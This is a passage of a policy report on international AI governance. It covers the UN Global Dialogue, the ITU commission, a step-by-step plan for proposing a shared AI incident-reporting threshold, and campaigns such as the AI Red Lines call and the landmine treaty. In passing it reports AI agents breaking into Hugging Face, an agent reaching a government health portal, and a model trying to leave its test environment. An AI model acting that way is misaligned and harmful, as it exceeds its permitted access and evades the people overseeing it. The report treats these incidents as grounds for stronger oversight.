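
In these submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. IT-Online, which reproduced the UN's announcement, adds that more than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking does not represent public opinion. It is still a fairly good guide for advocates to the next session, where the diplomats who have to agree will mostly want help using AI.

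Attendees had limited opportunities to engage directly with governments, five coalitions reported in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). More than 30 organisations had already written to the co-chairs in April with recommendations on taking part, according to Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co-Chairs* (2026). For the next session, the coalitions want help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

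Some of the same people had more success reaching officials next door, at the UN's Geneva headquarters. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, 180 policymakers, advocates, academics and industry representatives met there for a day. The UN Human Rights Office co-organised the event, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026).

### The commission without civil society

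The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched an AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026, days before the Dialogue, and the commission first met on 8 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports about 44 members. They include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Singapore and other countries, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

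A day later, more than 45 organisations and experts objected in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) that civil society and academia seemed to have no meaningful place on the commission, although the ITU had spent two decades defending internet governance that includes both. They asked for independent members from these groups and a permanent way to contribute expertise. They also asked the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel, and requested a meeting with Bogdan-Martin that week. It is unclear whether she agreed to any of this.

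Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, says in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that groups working with vulnerable people hear soonest from people harmed by AI. Excluding these groups therefore leaves the commission with less information and less legitimacy.

The commission's main task is to expand access to AI. It cannot make rules, and the American and Chinese governments are not members, which makes the missing seats a smaller loss for someone seeking a safety agreement. The larger problem is that company executives now meet regularly with presidents and prime ministers, while their critics have to ask for a meeting. The letter also appeared after the commission's members had been chosen and had met. An organisation that hears of a new body should ask for a seat while the founders are still choosing members,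 as GovAI did with its advice to Sunak's officials.

### What makes an approach credible

Advisers often recommend that outsiders ask an office for something it can do, bring text it can use, name their technical experts, disclose their funding, and stay independent of companies and rival governments. The evidence for these recommendations is uneven.

The advice about powers is the best supported because it follows from law and procedure. A summit host could arrange most of GovAI's suggestions without a parliament's approval, which made them easy to adopt, whether or not officials took them from GovAI.

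Some evidence, nearly all of it from participants, supports bringing draft text to officials. Shanahan said the American and Chinese experts talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in writing. Officials also have little time, and a diplomat can forward a sentence to colleagues more easily than a general concern. But no one seems to have compared proposals that came with a draft to those that didn't.

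Well-known experts probably find it easier to get a meeting. Chinese ministers and officials have many reasons to see Yao, who trained a generation of the country's computer scientists, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate. But it is hard to tell how much their reputations helped and how much their hosts' connections did, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to organise the 2025 dialogue. A small group without a laureate can at least name the engineer who will answer technical questions. GovAI did well enough with an almost anonymous workshop, but it already had a reputation.

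The recommendation to disclose funding rests on practitioners' judgement, and none of the cases above shows an official accepting or rejecting advice because of who paid for it. The reasoning is still sound, since an official who repeats an outsider's argument may later have to defend its source. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. A sceptical official will find that out quickly, so a group with such a funder should mention the connection first and explain who controls its conclusions. Groups that work in Washington with money or instructions from a foreign government may also have to register as its agents under American law.

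Some evidence suggests that experts don't need to be independent to reach officials. Company executives got seats on the ITU commission that independent groups did not. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere held two meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with the governments' knowledge. Researchers from Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu have signed IDAIS statements. Companies are heard because they know things about their models that officials want to learn.

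Independence matters more when a proposal must persuade several governments. Chinese officials will distrust a reporting rule that an American laboratory helped to write, and American officials will distrust one from a Beijing ministry. A group can still consult companies on whether a rule would work, as long as it discloses which ones it consulted and decides the final wording itself.

### A common threshold for incident reports, step by step

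Suppose a four-person non-profit in Ottawa wants governments to agree on which AI incidents they must report to each other. It begins in January 2027 with little money and no contacts among ministers.

Its first document should be a technical note of about four pages that compares existing rules. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In China, some operators have to report the more serious grades of cybersecurity incident within an hour. The note should then propose one sentence, for example:

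*A government that learns that an AI system has acted outside its developer's control, and may have affected another participant's networks or public safety, will alert that participant within 24 hours.*

The note's drafters should test this sentence on real cases. It would cover the OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government health portal, but not a model that tried and failed to leave its test environment. The Hugging Face break-in is less clear. The company is based in New York but has users almost everywhere, so officials would have to decide whether possible access to foreign users' data counts. An expert in computer emergencies and someone who has tested advanced models should check and sign the note. The last page should list the organisation's funders and any companies it consulted.

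| When | Whom to contact | Document | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Technical note | Correct mistakes and try the sentence on two more cases |
| Mid-January | Emil Michael's committee in the Super Intelligence Force | One-page letter | Ask companies whether an incident may have affected another country |
| Late January | Canada's innovation ministry, with a copy to the foreign ministry | The sentence and a one-page explanation | Propose it to the other governments that signed the Paris Call |
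| February | The EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute | Comparison with EU rules and Britain's planned standards | Point out any conflict |
| Late February | Fabiola Gianotti and the Swiss officials preparing the Geneva summit | The sentence, worded for a declaration | Include it in the first draft |
| March | The security centre at Tsinghua University | Glossary in Chinese and English | Discuss the terms in an unofficial dialogue |
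| April | Canada's mission to the UN in New York | 300-word summary and an offer of training | Raise it at the Global Dialogue in May |

The group consults the Canadian institute first because the institute's experts can find mistakes before the group shows the text to anyone who might reject it. The experts can comment without committing Canada to anything. If they decline, the group can ask a university laboratory.

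The Super Intelligence Force comes next only because its report to Trump is due on 12 February. Adding one question to the warning procedure that Michael's committee is designing would be enough for this purpose. The letter should use the term "super intelligence (SI)" and can mention that Trump told the Force to engage public interest groups. An American partner organisation should also sign, since the committee has little reason to answer four Canadians. The committee may still not answer, but the rest of the plan does not depend on a reply.

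Canada's innovation ministry is the most important contact. Canada has signed the Paris Call, which gives it a reason to care about incident reporting, and it can propose wording to the five other signatories. The group should ask which official handles the Call and request a 20-minute meeting. If the ministry refuses, the group can take the same one-page document to the Dutch foreign ministry or to Norway, ideally through a local partner organisation.

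EU officials need to see the text before it goes much further, because a binding version might conflict with the AI Act. The group may already know someone to approach. The Future Society, a non-profit, brought the UN's technology envoy and an adviser from the EU's AI Office to a 2025 meeting on serious AI incidents.

The proposal has a much better chance in Geneva if a government supports it, so the Canadian ministry should hear about it a month before the Swiss do. The Swiss can still add the sentence to a first draft on their own initiative.

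A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina proposed talks on terminology and a way for the American and Chinese governments to communicate about AI incidents, so her colleagues would probably find a glossary useful. The group should ask them only how its sentence fits China's four grades. It should not ask them to endorse the sentence, because an endorsement would have to come from a ministry and could make American officials suspicious.

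At the UN, offering training matters as much as the sentence, because a government with no one who can assess an AI incident gains little from being told about one. The five civil society coalitions have already asked governments to converge on incident reporting and could add their names.

Four people may not have time for all seven steps. If they can manage only three, they should approach the institute, their own ministry and the Swiss organisers, and let Canadian officials take the text to Brussels and New York. They should also keep a dated copy of every version so that, if a similar sentence later appears in a declaration, they can show what they proposed and when. They will still need an official to confirm where the sentence came from.

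## What public campaigns have obtained from governments

Campaigners publicly ask governments for things that experts often suggest in private. A campaign's signatures are easy to count, but their effect is much harder to determine. A government that acts after a petition may be responding to an accident, a rival or its own officials, and might have done the same without the petition. An assessment of each campaign should therefore identify what the government did afterwards and whether anything besides timing links that action to the campaign.

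Recent AI campaigns have obtained little that anyone can trace to them. In the clearest case, 22 political leaders seem to have adapted a sentence from a letter by AI company employees. The campaign against landmines obtained a treaty, but AI campaigners face only partly similar conditions.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and an AI research centre at Berkeley organised the campaign. The proposed red lines could cover what people do with AI and how AI systems behave. More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By the summer of 2026,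 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

The signatories want governments to reach an agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They do not specify the red lines. The organisers offer examples, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human authorization, but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier for people who would disagree about specific red lines to sign. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, as did PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* objected that the organisers had left the details to governments, when the details are "kinda the hard part".

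The organisers also suggested several steps towards an agreement, so it is possible to compare their plan with what governments did.

| Step the organisers suggested | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that relies on voluntary cooperation |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | The panel published a short paper on loss of human control |
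| The Global Dialogue summarises agreed red lines in July 2026 | The co-chairs published a summary in their own names |
| A group of countries promotes red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS | Norway and Finland launched a call for control of advanced models and asked the G7 and G20 to do more |
| The General Assembly invites negotiations, or a group of ministers opens them, by the end of 2026 | Neither |

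The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026 by asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if governments kept to that schedule, they would finish about eleven months after the campaign's deadline. The summit's written result, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

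### What prompted the leaders' call

One government action came close to what the campaign requested. On 21 September 2026, a day before the first anniversary of the campaign's launch, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a political declaration. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the 22 first signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission.

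The signatories want AI companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a threshold resembles a red line, but crossing it leads to a meeting and not necessarily a penalty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement.

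The leaders cite recent incidents and warnings from scientists and executives as their reasons, and mention no campaign. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from AI company representatives, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* says the trigger was reports about the abilities of the newest systems.

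The campaign's own account doesn't show a connection either. The organisers say they have engaged with diplomats from more than 20 countries, and name eight governments or blocs whose representatives attended their workshops. Of these, Canada, Denmark, Singapore and the EU later signed the leaders' call at its launch, but Britain, Brazil, India and Japan did not. Norway and Finland, which started the call, are not among the eight, though campaigners may well have met their officials elsewhere. The campaign's claims also need checking, because the organisers count US Vice President JD Vance among the supporters of binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his warning in Paris against excessive regulation.

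The campaign may have made the term "red lines" more familiar. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But scientists at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had used the term in March 2024, so Türk could have taken it from somewhere other than the campaign.

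Three days after the leaders' call, CeSIA, The Future Society and the event organiser AI Safety Connect published a narrower request. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. It also calls for immediate negotiations on common thresholds and an authority to verify them. This partly answers Gizmodo's objection, because a diplomat can start drafting from one specific limit.

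### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A day later it had 1,224 signatures, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want governments to be able to slow AI research done by AI in every leading company at once, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. They argued that no company or country will slow down alone while its competitors continue.

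*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's cofounders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic also welcomed the letter. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who later started another AI company, wanted developers to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

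Nothing the US government has announced since then, including the September agreement with China, amounts to the effort they requested. Some members of Congress went further. On 16 September, a bipartisan group urged House leaders to advance AI guardrails and respond to "these warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The phrase seems to refer to recent incidents.

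The letter seems to have had more effect in Oslo and Helsinki. Its second paragraph begins "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large may need", and goes on to "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" and "strengthen oversight". The leaders' September call says "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now", and then that "we" must address the risks and strengthen oversight. Someone drafting the leaders' call probably drew on the employees' letter, as Støre's remark about company representatives also suggests, though the two groups could conceivably have written these passages independently or used the same earlier text.

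This is the best evidence that any of the recent AI appeals affected a government text, but the leaders replaced the employees' main request, the option to buy time, with a general statement of the need to act. Stubb and Støre chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), Støre says that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that allows people to stay in control, while Stubb lists slowing down as an option but prefers cooperation. Asking for less presumably helped them recruit other leaders.

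### Briefing legislators one at a time

Staff at ControlAI, a British non-profit, meet legislators individually, explain the risk of extinction from highly capable AI, and ask them to support a public statement. The statement calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than 100 supported the statement by December 2025, including MPs and members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. ControlAI publishes the supporters' names, so others can check how many there are.

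A year later, the government had still not introduced the law, because it wants an international agreement first. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a Manchester Compact has some of the same aims, but there is no public evidence that the briefings led to it. British legislators cannot open international talks, but they would gain influence if a treaty required new law, and some of those briefed as backbenchers may be ministers by then.

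Swiss legislators got a more visible result. The government had to answer their October 2026 motion on the Geneva summit, and agreed to it within weeks. It is unclear whether any campaign caused the motion. Groups that brief legislators should ask them to take similar steps that call for a government answer. In Britain, for example, an MP can put a written question to the technology department, and the minister's answer puts on public record what the government will and will not do.

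### How Axworthy took landmines out of a consensus forum

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, with Jody Williams as its coordinator. Governments first addressed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any party can block a decision. In May 1996, after two and a half years of preparation and talks, the parties adopted a protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them.

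During those talks, campaigners identified the delegations that wanted a complete ban and brought them together in separate meetings. About 40 governments supported a ban by the end. Canada then invited interested states to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. Only governments that endorsed the aim of a ban could take part fully, and fifty did so. The others could observe, so opponents of a ban could not weaken the text as they had in the CCW.

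Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed the conference by inviting every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had warned very few other governments, and some allied diplomats were furious. In the same speech, he told campaigners that it was partly up to them to ensure that governments came.

A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Norway and South Africa shared the work with Canada. Austria wrote the draft. Belgium hosted a meeting in June 1997 at which 97 governments promised to finish the treaty that year, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September. The rules there let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew its proposals when the other delegations refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

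The evidence that this campaign influenced governments is strong. The minister who started the negotiations publicly asked campaigners for help, and they attended the talks as official observers. The final text contained their main demand, a ban without exceptions for particular regions. The Red Cross was also pressing for a ban, so the campaign does not deserve all the credit. The campaign could not have called a treaty conference itself, and without a foreign minister willing to annoy his country's allies, it might have obtained only the weak protocol of 1996.

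The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. It still changed what most other countries do, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Campaigners for AI red lines cite it as proof that middle powers can make binding rules without the largest military powers. They are right, but those powers can also stay outside the rules for decades, as they have with this treaty.

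### What Stop Killer Robots gained

Several veterans of the landmine campaign helped launch Stop Killer Robots, which calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons, in London in April 2013. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to a French proposal to discuss such weapons for the first time. The timing fits the campaign's claim that it put the subject on the agenda, although a UN human rights expert had also called for action that spring.

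Government support has grown since then. Only a handful of states favoured a ban in 2014. By 2025, the campaign's researchers counted about 130 in favour of a binding instrument. Austria has sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the subject since 2023, when 152 states voted for the first one. Guterres also adopted the campaign's goal and set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, according to CNA.

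The campaign still has no treaty, and it called the compromise that the CCW parties reached in November 2026 a "watered-down mandate". The consensus rule is one reason, but the landmine campaign faced the same rule and won a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. More importantly, no government has launched such negotiations for autonomous weapons, as Canada did for mines. The states that want a treaty have stayed in the CCW, partly because they hope to bring in the countries that build the weapons. Three of the seven states that proposed negotiations this time, Austria, Belgium and Mexico, were in the landmine core group, so they know how to run talks outside the CCW.

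A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to obtain than the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Retired American generals said publicly in the 1990s that the army could do without those mines, whereas armed forces now see autonomy as an advantage they may need in the next war. Mines had also injured a great many civilians, whom campaigners could bring to meetings. It is much harder to show that a machine chose a target, since two drones can look identical while only one runs the software that lets it attack without an operator. Governments that support a ban in a General Assembly vote, which does not bind them, may withdraw that support when their defence ministries have to give up a weapon.

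### Which conditions exist for AI

Some of the conditions that helped the landmine campaign already exist for AI, including a group of governments willing to begin without the largest powers. Canada, Norway and South Africa, which helped to lead the landmine talks, all signed the leaders' call in September 2026. Of the six governments that first signed Macron's Paris Call in November, all except France had also signed the September text. These governments could become a core group, although nobody has formally created one. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government had joined the Paris Call.

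AI campaigners also have more support from the industry they want to regulate than landmine campaigners had. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for limits on their own work, and no one organised that many employees of mine manufacturers to do the same. The AI employees' warnings reached Støre partly because they build the systems. However, governments may suspect that companies exaggerate the power of their products or want rules that suit them.

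The concentration of AI developers in a few countries is a serious disadvantage. About 50 countries had produced anti-personnel mines, and many of them joined the treaty and closed their production lines. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a coalition without those two has much less to give up. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, acknowledged on the day of the leaders' call that a few companies in a few countries control frontier research, and he saw this as a reason to use every diplomatic tool available. Macron argued in Barbados that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets, though this would not cover models they never sell.

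Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for landmines. A government that joined the landmine treaty had to destroy its stockpile, and others could count the mines. For AI, negotiators first have to define the prohibited behaviour precisely enough to test for it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, argues that a ban on self-replication is fairly easy to define because it concerns identifiable actions. A ban on seeking power is harder to define because a system may need more computing power or information for a harmless task that a user gave it. The post suggests describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then narrowing the grey area between them.

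Even with a good definition, according to the post, developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within the limit. They cannot fully explain how the models produce an answer, and users keep finding instructions that get around the safeguards. The post recommends that governments require the proof anyway, as they do for nuclear power stations, and let developers find methods that can meet the standard.

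This is a defensible safety rule, but it would make an agreement harder to obtain. If no current model can pass, a government that accepts the rule may be agreeing to halt its own companies' work. Washington and Beijing would probably both refuse. Campaigners would be more likely to win rules that inspectors can check now, such as whether a company gave independent evaluators access before release or reported an incident on time. A ban on particular behaviour could follow once tests for it are reliable.

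### Can signatures produce a sponsor?

Critics of open letters argue that famous names cannot replace a government willing to sponsor a proposal. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* described the Red Lines call as the latest of many appeals that increasingly feel like "experts screaming into the void", and expressed doubt that the United States or China would act on it. Former leaders have contacts and prestige, but they cannot submit a UN resolution or instruct a delegation. The Red Lines campaign's press release highlighted Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy, but of their countries, only Ireland was among the first to sign the leaders' call a year later.

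Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, raised a different objection, telling cash.ch that a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. He thinks the EU and the US government should enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. Campaigners can ask for both a global agreement and enforcement, but a small organisation may have to choose. Prosecutors can act much sooner than treaty negotiators, though only after someone has broken a law.

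Campaigners who are told they need a sponsor reply that public pressure produces sponsors. Canada's role in the landmine treaty supports them, because Axworthy acted after several years of campaigning had made a ban popular and shown him which governments would follow. The evidence from AI is weaker. Støre and Stubb came forward within a year of the Red Lines call, but by their own account they were responding to accidents and to people inside the industry. Stop Killer Robots doesn't fit either side's argument well, since it has had public support and willing sponsors for years and still has no treaty. Its sponsors have lacked a forum where they can decide without the objectors.

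A campaign that already has a sympathetic government should therefore ask it for a specific act. Axworthy named a city and a year. The leaders' call of September 2026 includes no date or place for another meeting, and Guterres set a deadline in Barbados without naming a host for the talks. Guterres is about to leave office, so another leader will have to take this up. Campaigners could ask Støre and Stubb to invite the signatories to a drafting conference in 2027, circulate a text beforehand, and allow a vote if consensus fails. If the two leaders refused, campaigners would at least know to look for another host.
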